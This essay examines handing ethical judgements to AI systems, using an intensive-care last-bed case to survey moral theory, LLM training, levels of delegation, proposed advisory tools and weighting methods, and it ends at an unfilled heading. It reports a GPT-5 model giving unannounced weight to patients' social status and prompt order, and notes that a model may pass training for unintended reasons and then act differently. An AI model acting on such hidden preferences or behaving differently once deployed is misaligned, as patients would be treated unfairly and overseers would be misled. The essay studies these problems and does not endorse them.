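# Delegating ethical evaluation and trade-off judgements to AI systems

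## What an ethical judgement consists of and how much of it can be delegated

An ethical judgement is a conclusion about whether an option is right or wrong, or better or worse than the alternatives. Doctors, judges, managers and parents make such judgements all the time, usually with help from colleagues, guidelines or committees. In recent years they have also begun to ask AI systems, mainly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Some people ask only what they should consider, others ask for an answer, and some institutions are considering letting software act on its own answer.

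Delegation here means letting another agent carry out part or all of a judgement or decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for the task. The wider definition suits ethics better, because an adviser can shape a choice without being given authority over it.

### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed. When beds are scarce, its published rule limits eligibility to patients with at least a 30 per cent predicted chance of recovery. A patient arrives whose estimate is 28 per cent. Nobody else needs the bed now, but the unit usually fills, and an eligible patient will probably arrive before this one leaves. An exception would help one identifiable person now. Keeping the rule protects later patients, who cannot yet be identified, and public trust that the hospital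 treats people equally. These effects on later patients and public trust are systemic, meaning that they reach a rule, an institution or a group beyond the individuals directly involved.

Shortages of intensive-care beds are routine. In the survey *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy*, 44.8 per cent of intensive-care physicians said that potential patients outnumber beds one to three times a week, and 7.9 per cent said this happens daily. About half said the situation is always or usually an ethical dilemma.

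In 2016, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine issued a resolution that sorts patients into five priority groups for intensive care, mainly by their need for life support and their chance of recovery. Dying patients come last and in general should not be admitted, but the resolution lets the physician make an exception based on the particulars of the case. In *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, Ramos and Forte (2021) test the resolution against the philosopher Norman Daniels's four conditions for fair rationing: the rule and its rationale must be public, the reasons must be ones that people seeking fair terms would accept as relevant, there must be a way to appeal, and someone must enforce the other three conditions. They found no mechanism in the resolution for reviewing a decision about a particular patient.

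The physician has a professional duty to fight for her patient, but her post also makes her the gatekeeper. Joynt and Schwarz (2026), in *Admission to intensive care*, hold that in a real shortage justice takes priority over loyalty to the individual. They would exclude even the patient's own wishes, because they think counting how badly someone wants the bed would bias the choice. The surveyed physicians disagreed, at least in their answers, and ranked the patient's wishes among the most important factors in allocating the last bed.

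Another view is that the dilemma is false. *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) presents a debate between surgeons over two patients with nearly equal medical claims. In it, Scully cites ethicists who say that each patient should simply be assessed on his or her own merits. This advice is of limited help, because a threshold for times of scarcity exists to account for patients who may arrive next, and an assessment that ignores them already favours the patients who are there now.

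### The steps of a judgement

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing them, and recommending an action consistent with that weighing. In practice, somebody must also adopt the recommendation before it changes anything, and this fifth step completes the judgement. For the physician, the steps are as follows.

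1. **Establish the facts.** How ill is the patient, what could an ordinary ward do for her, and how soon will the next candidate arrive?
2. **Identify the considerations.** A consideration is a fact that counts morally for or against an option. Her chance of survival counts for admission, and the hospital's public commitment to its rule counts against.
3. **Assign weights.** A weight is how much a consideration counts relative to the others in this choice.
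4. **Reach a verdict.** The verdict is the all-things-considered conclusion about what should happen.
5. **Decide and act.** Someone with authority adopts the verdict, and the patient does or does not get the bed.

The second step is less mechanical than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* points out that some facts matter only indirectly. A promise normally gives a reason to keep it, but coercion may cancel that reason without itself being a reason for or against keeping the promise. An error in the 28 per cent estimate would similarly undercut the reason for refusal without being a separate reason to admit.

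The third step requires a trade-off judgement, which is about how much of one good to give up for another when it isn't possible to have both in full. The same entry gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes a child in a burning building. For illustration, it assigns 100 units of weight to the rescue and 25 to the promise. It adds that philosophers dispute whether weights have precise values at all. Formal methods of weighing are nevertheless meant to provide such values.

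The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) argues that neither looking carefully at the facts nor applying the correct moral theory can always replace weighing competing considerations. A medical researcher may correctly see that a patient is ill and that treating him would divert resources from research that would help future sufferers, yet still not know what to do. Applying a theory doesn't remove the difficulty, because people revise theories when the implications for particular cases seem wrong on reflection. A theory rich enough to be plausible will also contain conflicts of its own, which no set of priority rules is likely to cover completely.

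### Three families of ethical theory

The theories are still worth knowing, since most disagreement about weights goes back to them.

Under consequentialism, whether an option is right depends on its outcomes. In the crudest form, act utilitarianism, an act is permissible if and only if it produces the most total pleasure of any option. A consequentialist physician would compare the expected benefit of admitting the patient with that of holding the bed, including how an exception would affect later compliance with the rule. Joynt and Schwarz report that recent international guidance favours a modified version of this approach, which gives priority to those most likely to benefit. They concede that a lottery would treat individuals more equally, but say it would sometimes give the bed to someone with almost no prospects and turn away someone with good ones. John Stuart Mill admitted that people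 generally cannot do the full calculation. He relied on secondary principles learned from experience, and an admission threshold is a principle of this kind.

Deontology holds that duties and rights limit what people may do, even when crossing those limits would produce a better overall outcome. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but many change their minds when the number saved is a billion, which suggests that the right to life has great but not infinite weight. Immanuel Kant's test is whether the intention behind an act could serve as a universal rule. If every physician bent the threshold for her own patient, there would be no threshold, which seems to favour refusal. However, the duty of fidelity to one's own patient is also deontological, and it favours bending the threshold.

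Virtue ethics starts from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory*, Aristotle holds that human beings aim to exemplify excellence of character. The physician's question then becomes what a fair, compassionate and practically wise person would do in her place. The theory offers no formula for allocating the bed. It puts more stress on noticing what matters and on motive, so refusing an exception out of fairness to later patients differs from refusing it to avoid paperwork.

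### How a language model produces moral language

An LLM begins as a text predictor. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a vast body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Much of that text consists of people arguing about promises, blame and fairness, and a network that predicts such text well can also generate it. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) stresses the drawback for hospitals, which is that a confident answer may be wrong because the output rests on statistical association and not on verified fact.

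Developers then train the model to follow instructions and produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Zhu and Lazar recall that researchers used to expect that machines would need something more deliberate to gain moral understanding, such as a moral theory programmed in symbols. Pretraining and human feedback turned out to be enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning".

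Written principles now supplement the raters. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also generates training material from the document, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

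*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, observes that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and resist manipulation, but fail to anticipate every situation. It mostly favours cultivated judgement, and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very serious or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. A commentary in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian to its core. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, has hard rules that users cannot override and defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". If that is right, a more capable model still needs someone to choose its values. Writing those values down does not guarantee that the model will adopt them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training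 for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Evaluating, predicting and carrying out

When an LLM answers a moral question, it might be predicting what people would say or evaluating the options, and the two are easy to confuse because it learns from what people have written. In *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini predict whether physicians would discharge a patient, and compared the predictions with what the physicians decided. A model with a perfect score on such a test would match the physicians' decisions, including any tendency to discharge frail patients too early. "Most physicians would make an exception here" is also a prediction. It may be good evidence that the exception is justified, since experienced people often agree for good reasons,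 but the patient's family could fairly ask what those reasons are.

Carrying out a choice is separate from making it. Once the physician has decided, software can reserve the bed and notify the ward without assessing whether she was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attaches a different responsibility to each. A prediction has to be accurate and fair, and a recommendation has to rest on proper grounds. A decision requires the person adopting the recommendation to use judgement rather than act by reflex. Execution raises the questions of whether the act is permitted and whether anyone can reverse it.

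### A scale of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later distinguished types of automation as well as levels, and warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents by the role left to the user. The last role is that of an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

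For an ethical judgement, a scale can follow the five steps.

| Degree of delegation | What the machine does about the bed | What the physician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Estimates the patient's chance of recovery and the time until the next admission | Everything from identifying considerations onwards |
| Lists considerations | Notes the benefit to her, the claims of later patients and the value of equal treatment | Weighs them and concludes |
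| Proposes weights | Suggests that a two-point shortfall matters little and equal treatment a great deal | Accepts or changes the weights and concludes |
| Recommends a verdict | Advises keeping the rule | Decides whether to follow the advice |
| Decides subject to veto | Refuses admission unless she objects within ten minutes | Can stop the refusal |
| Decides alone | Assigns the bed | Learns the result |

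Letting a machine supply facts is mostly harmless, but the rule depends on a number. Joynt and Schwarz find that doctors' own forecasts are about as good as many common scoring systems, and sometimes better, and that both leave a lot of uncertainty about an individual patient. A machine that reports 28 per cent without a margin of error makes the patient's failure to qualify look more certain than it is.

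Devanand and colleagues, who sort hospital uses of LLMs by possible harm and reversibility, accept using a model to highlight relevant considerations if a clinician checks the output. Even this use gives the model some power over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. If the model's list of considerations omits later patients, the physician may never think of them, despite being free to decide.

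She can dispute weights that the system proposes, but a recommendation alone hides the weights behind it. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 chat model choose 30,618 times between two patients for scarce services such as an early specialist appointment. They told the model that the patients' need, prognosis and expected benefit were identical, but social characteristics still strongly affected its choices. An Indigenous patient had an 80.7 per cent predicted chance of selection against an otherwise equal White patient, and a high-status professional had a 30.5 per cent chance against a service worker. The model also picked the patient listed first in the prompt 76.6 per cent of the time.

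One could defend part of this pattern. In the debate that Scully and colleagues stage, Goldberg gives the bed to a patient with poor English and little money because a delay would hurt him more. But nobody could defend the effect of order. The design makes every clinical factor equal and then forces a choice, so a slight preference can change the results a lot. The figures do not show how far these preferences would override a real difference in need, but they do show that a recommendation can contain weights that nobody chose or announced. Sade suggests that the physician might flip a coin when there is a true tie.

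Devanand and colleagues put triage in their highest-risk tier, which they consider unsuitable for routine use. One reason is their doubt about the models' capability, but their literature search ended in January 2025, so this doubt concerns models well behind the current ones. Their other reason is that a wrong refusal may be irreversible, which applies however good the model is.

If the physician does nothing, a decision subject to veto takes effect and a recommendation does not. In practice, this difference can disappear. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how supervisors under pressure or handling high volumes come to approve outputs without real scrutiny, while the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a European case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the court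 treated the score as the decision because the lender adopted it without further assessment.

At the top of the scale, the machine decides alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats trusting fully autonomous agents with moral decisions as a limit case that people may never choose to permit, because current agents severely lack the ability to make them. It bases this assessment mostly on work from 2020 to 2023, and Zhu and Lazar rate recent models far more highly.

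There is a case for delegating some ethical judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty about how well the system's values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and how much it can do that one cannot. Delegating a particular type of problem can be rational even when the values match imperfectly, if the gain in accuracy or ability is large enough. People already delegate in this way to financial advisers, who want fees their clients would rather not pay. In medical triage, the alternative to an AI system is a physician who may be tired, and Ramos and Forte cite evidence that human triage varies with things like the patient's personality.

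How far up the scale the hospital should go depends on whether the machine judges well, including in cases its makers did not foresee. It also depends on how the machine affects its users, since a physician who has followed good advice two hundred times may no longer be checking it, and on who answers to the patient's family if the refusal was a mistake, since the software cannot. The hardest question is whether people should keep some part of the judgement however well the machine performs, and if so, which part.

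## Roles proposed for AI in ethical decisions

Most proposals for using AI in ethical decisions delegate only part of the judgement, and they differ on which part. The table lists five roles. In the usual version of each, a person still makes the final decision.

| Role | What the machine takes in | What it returns | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The user's moral principles and the facts of the situation | The option that best fits those principles | Choosing the principles, and taking or rejecting the advice |
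| Socratic questioner | The user's tentative answer and reasons | Questions, objections and missing facts | The verdict |
| Preference predictor | Survey data, or a patient's own records and writing | An estimate of what the patient would have chosen | Deciding how far to rely on the estimate |
| Case scorer | A clinical case described in numbers | A score for or against treatment | Fairness between patients, and the decision |
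| Mediator | The written opinions and criticisms of a group | A statement the group may be able to accept | Voting on the statement and deciding what to do with it |

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people often fall short of their own moral standards for lack of information, time or attention. Someone who cares about recycling, for example, may put a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. They propose software to help people meet their standards. The user enters her principles, and the software gathers the relevant facts and works out which option complies best with those principles. It can also rank the other options. Many people have never formulated any principles, so the software could also ask what they consider appropriate in various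 situations and derive rules from the answers.

This adviser is modelled on the "ideal observer" in the philosopher Roderick Firth's theory of what moral statements mean. Roughly, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can hold them all in mind at once. It is consistent, has no passions and no stake in the matter, and is otherwise like a normal human being. Critics objected that nobody fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could at least help people come closer to it.

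The answers from Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser depend on the user's principles, whereas the verdict of Firth's observer is the same whoever is asking. The adviser would consider only expected utility for a strict utilitarian, but for a religious user it would give expected utility whatever weight her views allow. Giubilini and Savulescu think this is necessary to respect the user's autonomy. The adviser also needs the user's principles because it cannot know everything and must have some criterion for which facts to look for.

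This design is of limited help to the physician with one free intensive-care bed and a patient two points below the threshold. The adviser will probably recommend admission if she has told it that loyalty to her own patient comes first, and it will recommend refusal if she has put equal treatment first. Either answer would be consistent with her ranking, but she finds it hard to decide how much each consideration should count, and she would have to decide that before the software could start. The adviser is most useful where the principle is clear and the facts are hard to get, as with the cup.

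Giubilini and Savulescu expect their proposed artificial moral advisor to help people revise their principles. The software might tell a user with utilitarian principles to give half her income to charity. She might then decide that her duty is to give a third, or that she is not a utilitarian after all. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. However, the user does not have to reconsider her principles and can ignore the advice.

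Because a user might also enter wicked principles, Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters", chosen with the help of a panel of experts, which would for instance stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the adviser would be unreliable in cases where killing is justified, but consider such cases rare. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, answer that moral values conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination, for example, could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, add that setting such limits already means taking a position on right and wrong, which the design meant to leave to the user.

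Liu and colleagues' main objection is psychological. The adviser presupposes that a person has reasonably stable values, which she can enter and then fail to live up to. According to the research they review, people construct their values as they need them, influenced by the situation, recent experience and the framing of the choice. A user could therefore never enter her "true" values free of bias. The same influences would affect her reaction to the advice, so Liu and colleagues expect users to accept recommendations that suit them and reject the rest. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes the related complaint that people often do not recognise the values they hold.

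The objection probably proves less than Liu and colleagues intend. They regard much of the variability as useful because people have to respond to new situations, and some of it surely is. But a person whose verdict changes with the wording of the question would usually want to know, and an adviser that kept a record of their earlier answers could point out the change. The objection is much stronger against an adviser that someone sets up once and then trusts for years.

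### A questioner that gives no verdict

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object to the adviser for a different reason. Once the user has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject its conclusion, and she need not understand how the conclusion follows. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) predicts that such a user will not get better at moral reasoning, and that without the software she would make the same decisions as she did before using it.

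Lara and Deckers propose an AI assistant that questions users as Socrates did. The user offers a tentative answer to a moral question, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user defends or revises it. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, the assistant in the original proposal would supply empirical support, clarify concepts, check logic, alert users to their personal limitations and advise on how to carry out a decision. It would also draw on the main ethical theories to test whether a judgement is ethically plausible. Lara's expanded version, called SocrAI, adds practice in imagining how other people think and feel. He limits this practice to understanding their point of view, because requiring users to care about it would commit the assistant to a substantive value.

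Lara wants the assistant to be neutral about such values and strict only about the quality of reasoning. He sees a technical advantage in this, because standards of good argument rarely conflict, while moral principles often do. Full neutrality is hard to achieve, however, because the assistant has to choose which weakness in the user's reasoning to question. Asking the physician about the patients who will arrive tomorrow pushes her towards refusal, while asking what she owes the patient in front of her pushes her the other way. A good questioner would ask both, but the order and persistence of the questions would still influence her. Galatolo and colleagues, who favour the Socratic approach, complain that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow.

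People may also be unwilling to use an AI that questions its users. Lara concedes that the experience would often be unpleasant and would appeal mainly to people who already share Socrates's view that an unexamined life is not worth living. The questioning would also be too slow for a physician who has ten minutes to allocate a bed, though it might greatly benefit the committee that writes the hospital's admission rule.

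When Lara was writing, the technology was a serious obstacle, and he looked to IBM's Project Debater and GPT-3 as starting points. Today a user can get a passable version of his assistant by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask questions and withhold its verdict. However, she can still demand the verdict halfway through, a weakness that Lara's purpose-built assistant would not have.

### A predictor of what a patient would have wanted

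Some decisions depend on the wishes of a person who can no longer express them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who suffers a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her family disagrees about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

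When a patient cannot make a treatment decision, many legal systems ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Surrogates find the task distressing and are often wrong. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated, surrogates identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance.

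Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014, although *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. The predictor would use a large survey in which people state what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and give details such as age, education and religion. It would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of people like her. An obvious objection is that her wishes may differ from theirs. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* bases this objection on autonomy, arguing that a decision about a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, which correlations across a population do not capture.

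Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version, the P4, to meet this complaint. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a small specialised body of text. This text would be by or about the patient, and might include health records, answers to medical questionnaires, emails and social media posts. Developers could give the medically relevant material more influence by repeating it more often during training. The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain these preferences are. The survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women in her situation would refuse further tube feeding, while the P4 might estimate from her own writing that she would accept it.

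Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed their own prototype. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) instead cites a similar system, built by other researchers using somewhat different methods, which reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Its developers describe this as on a par with or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. If so, surrogates generally do better than chance, and the less favourable finding in the 2024 paper applies to the harder cases. Families would most want help in those cases, so average accuracy over all cases is not the most useful measure.

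Nobody can check the prediction for a patient who never recovers. Even a patient who recovers may have changed, so her later opinion is imperfect evidence of her earlier one. Earp and colleagues propose to test predictors on competent people who answer questions about hypothetical situations, and to compare the results with those of surrogates. Where possible, they would also compare predictions with the preferences people state shortly before losing capacity. This seems reasonable, though people's answers about a hypothetical illness may differ from what they would choose once ill.

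A preference predictor estimates what a patient would want but does not evaluate the options. Its prediction is relevant to the decision only because, under the standard of substituted judgement, the patient's wishes should guide it. When one intensive-care bed is left, the predictor could help establish whether the patient would want intensive care at all, but it cannot help assess other patients' claims to the bed. One promising variation, which Earp and colleagues take from their commentators, would use the P4 earlier, to draft an advance directive as a starting point that the person can correct while still competent.

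### A scorer of clinical cases

The Medical Ethics Advisor (METHAD) recommends for or against a treatment. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, built it on three of the four principles that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use to analyse medical cases: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for autonomy. METHAD does not use the fourth principle, justice.

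The user describes a case through up to twenty inputs. They include the likely gain in length and quality of life, the risks, the patient's capacity to decide, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. The program then runs these values through a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which every node has a meaning that people can read, such as "autonomy". METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. A positive connection from one node to another means that more of the first produces more of the second, and each connection has its own strength. At every step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols:

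*a*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *a*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *a*ᵢ is the value of node *i*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from node *j* to node *i*, and *f* is an S-shaped function. The steps repeat until the values settle. The output node's value is the recommendation, on a scale from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues set the strengths with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random guesses, keeps and recombines those that come closest to the desired answers, and occasionally introduces random changes. The desired answers came from 69 cases in the medical ethics literature. Where a source gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD therefore learned in part to predict committees' decisions, even though its output reads as an evaluation.

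The system agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92 per cent of its training cases and 75 per cent of new cases. The drop is unsurprising with so few examples. The measure is also crude, because it treats any output of 0.5 or more as approval. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists gave 0.6, but 0.55 counts as right if they gave 1.0, although that gap is three times as large.

When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a blood transfusion, METHAD's scores for treating them anyway were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most training cases the patient wanted the beneficial treatment, so few cases showed that a refusal can override a large benefit. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding case variations in which autonomy was decisive. They could diagnose it because the map is readable, but they also had to know already that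 the scores were wrong, which would be harder in a case where ethicists are unsure.

METHAD leaves out justice because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources, and its developers did not want to choose between their views. It could advise on whether intensive care would be good for a patient, but the user would still have to decide whether that patient should get the last bed ahead of someone else.

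### What ethicists and physicians think of these tools

Academic debate about such tools has mostly concerned systems that did not exist. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 papers and found five tools under discussion. Only METHAD had reached a working proof of concept, and only one of the papers reported empirical research.

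Supporters and opponents both argued mainly about autonomy. Supporters hoped that better predictions would give more incapacitated patients the treatment they wanted, while opponents feared that statistical correlations would replace deliberation about the individual. Supporters also thought AI could relieve some of the strain on surrogates, but opponents thought a machine that contradicted surrogates might add to it. Most arguments about justice were critical and concerned biased training data or the risk that hospitals might tune a system to suit their budgets. Few papers raised concerns about whether anyone could explain the outputs. The search took place in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so the review contains little about the systems people now use.

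Physicians care more about explanations than those papers suggest. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about a hypothetical preference predictor. The physicians were hesitant about the tool but did not reject it, and they agreed that it must be explicable. In free-text answers, 122 mentioned faster decisions as a benefit and 88 mentioned objectivity. The most common fear, with 146 mentions, was that decisions would become less human. Another 55 mentioned overreliance, 46 mentioned wrong predictions, and only three saw no risks.

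The respondents had a higher opinion of human ethics consultation. Of those whose hospitals lacked it, 91.8 per cent saw a need for it. One physician said that a case review makes the team and the relatives stop and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient even wants it. Speed was the benefit of the tool that physicians mentioned most often, but a faster process could remove that pause. None of the respondents had used the predictor, so their answers are better evidence of what they would look for in such a tool than of how they would behave with one.

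### A mediator for divided groups

Hospitals, schools and governments often need a position that people with different values can share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system trained to draft such a position. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how it works.

Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group one or more of the winners. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the favourite, which the system uses to produce revised statements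 in the same way. After another vote, they choose between the initial and the revised winner. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues found that the groups were less divided after the mediated discussion, but that just showing people each other's opinions did not have this effect. Removing parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so good prose alone does not explain why people preferred them.

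Choosing how to combine the rankings is an ethical decision. Research on an earlier version of the system compared a rule that counted everyone's preferences equally with one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. In the 2024 study, the initial statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, which some people would call a bias and others a safeguard. The system's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case it would misrepresent their votes without their knowledge.

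The mediator is designed to produce agreement, but a group can agree on something unfair. If the hospital's staff and current patients used it to rewrite the admission rule, they might endorse a statement that neglected future patients, who would have submitted no opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People who only exchange text with a machine may reach a common position without dealing with each other.

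### General chatbots

Most people who want moral advice from a machine have access to a chatbot but not to any of these purpose-built systems. Galatolo and colleagues observe that people tend to credit language models with moral expertise and increasingly ask them for moral advice. A chatbot can fill several of the roles above, depending on how the user words the request. It can apply the user's principles, question her reasons, guess what her mother would have wanted, or draft a compromise for her family.

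*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT, using a test other researchers published in 2023. In the test, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean that her doctor considers necessary for her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles but recommended nothing. It also failed to distinguish between overriding the woman to protect her own life and overriding her to protect the baby, although the dilemma depends on that difference. METHAD had likewise given too little weight to refusals by competent patients. Meier accepts that one model's faults may not carry over to its successors, and the version tested is several generations old.

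A chatbot gives reasons in words, but these may not be what produced its answer. METHAD gives only a number, though anyone can inspect the weights behind it. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite score and a justification in words, and for now would leave real decisions to people.

Galatolo and colleagues set out what a chatbot would have to do to be a good moral assistant. Given a description of a dilemma, it should identify the realistic options and predict the consequences of each. It should then work out what abstract values such as loyalty or fairness require in that situation, check the options against those requirements, and show the user all of its reasoning. Because the rules come from the situation, this design copes better than a fixed list of principles with the variability that Liu and colleagues describe, though someone still has to supply the abstract values.

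The developer of a general chatbot does much of that work. OpenAI's Model Spec, with its fixed rules and adjustable defaults, is structured roughly like Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, in which users choose their principles within a set of filters. Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on the model's own judgement. Developers' policies also affect whether users get a verdict. Meier notes that restrictions often keep commercial chatbots from giving definitive ethical advice, so they list arguments instead. In practice, the companies that sell the chatbots make these choices, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu imagined a panel of moral experts making them.

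## Weighing competing considerations

Before calculating a trade-off, someone has to settle what the options are, which considerations bear on them, how well each option does on each consideration, and how the considerations combine. Most ethical disagreement is about how they combine. Any software that produces a verdict has a built-in method of combining considerations, whether or not its makers chose it deliberately.

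Suppose a physician has one free bed and a patient two points below the hospital's threshold. A committee scores the physician's two options from 0 to 10, once for the effects on the patient and once for the systemic effects on later patients and public trust.

| Option | Patient | System |
|---|---|---|
| Make an exception | 8 | 3 |
| Keep the rule | 4 | 7 |

Keeping the rule still scores 4 for the patient, because an ordinary ward can give her some help. This example assumes that everyone accepts these scores, though a real committee would not agree so fully.

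### Weighted sums, priority rules and thresholds

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the patient's weight is *w* and the system's is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- Exception: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Rule: 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

Both totals are 5.5 at *w* = 0.5. The exception wins above that value and the rule wins below it. The arithmetic doesn't determine what *w* should be, but the committee members only need to agree on which side of 0.5 it falls. If they would all put *w* below 0.4, for example, they can keep the rule.

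A weight also means nothing without the scale it applies to. If the committee had scored the patient's side from 0 to 20, her scores would be 16 and 8, and the verdict would change at *w* = 1/3. Asking people to rate the patient's importance from 0 to 1 is therefore a poor way to find *w*. It is better to ask for an exchange rate, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another. At *w* = 0.5, the committee would give up one point of systemic benefit for one point of benefit to the patient. Only such ratios affect choices, so the weights can be made to add up to one without changing any choice.

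The weighted sum also assumes that every point on a scale counts the same. Many people would disagree, since a small loss of public trust matters more to a hospital that has little trust left.

A strict priority rule ranks the considerations and uses the second only if the options tie on the first. With the patient first, the exception wins by 8 to 4. With the system first, the rule wins by 7 to 3. The size of the difference is irrelevant, so the exception would still win under a patient-first rule if it scored 4.1 for her and zero for everyone else. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) applies this kind of ranking to moral theories in a machine planner. In its example, stealing insulin is best under a utilitarian theory and waiting is best under an absolute theory, so the planner follows the higher-ranked theory. If the people concerned rank the theories equally, the planner needs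 another method.

A threshold can set a minimum that every option must meet. If the committee requires at least 5 for the system, the exception is ruled out. If it requires only 3, both options pass and the committee chooses the exception for its higher patient score. A threshold can also limit a duty, so that the rule binds unless breaking it would do enough good. The exception gains the patient four points, which is enough if the threshold is 3 but not if it is 5. Many people treat the duty not to kill in this way. Thresholds are easy to publish and check, but a tiny difference in a score can change the decision. The hospital's rule treats 29.9 per cent and 30 per cent differently, although no prognosis is that precise.

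Whichever method the hospital adopts, someone must choose a weight, an order or a cut-off, and in this case each method can lead to either verdict.

### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

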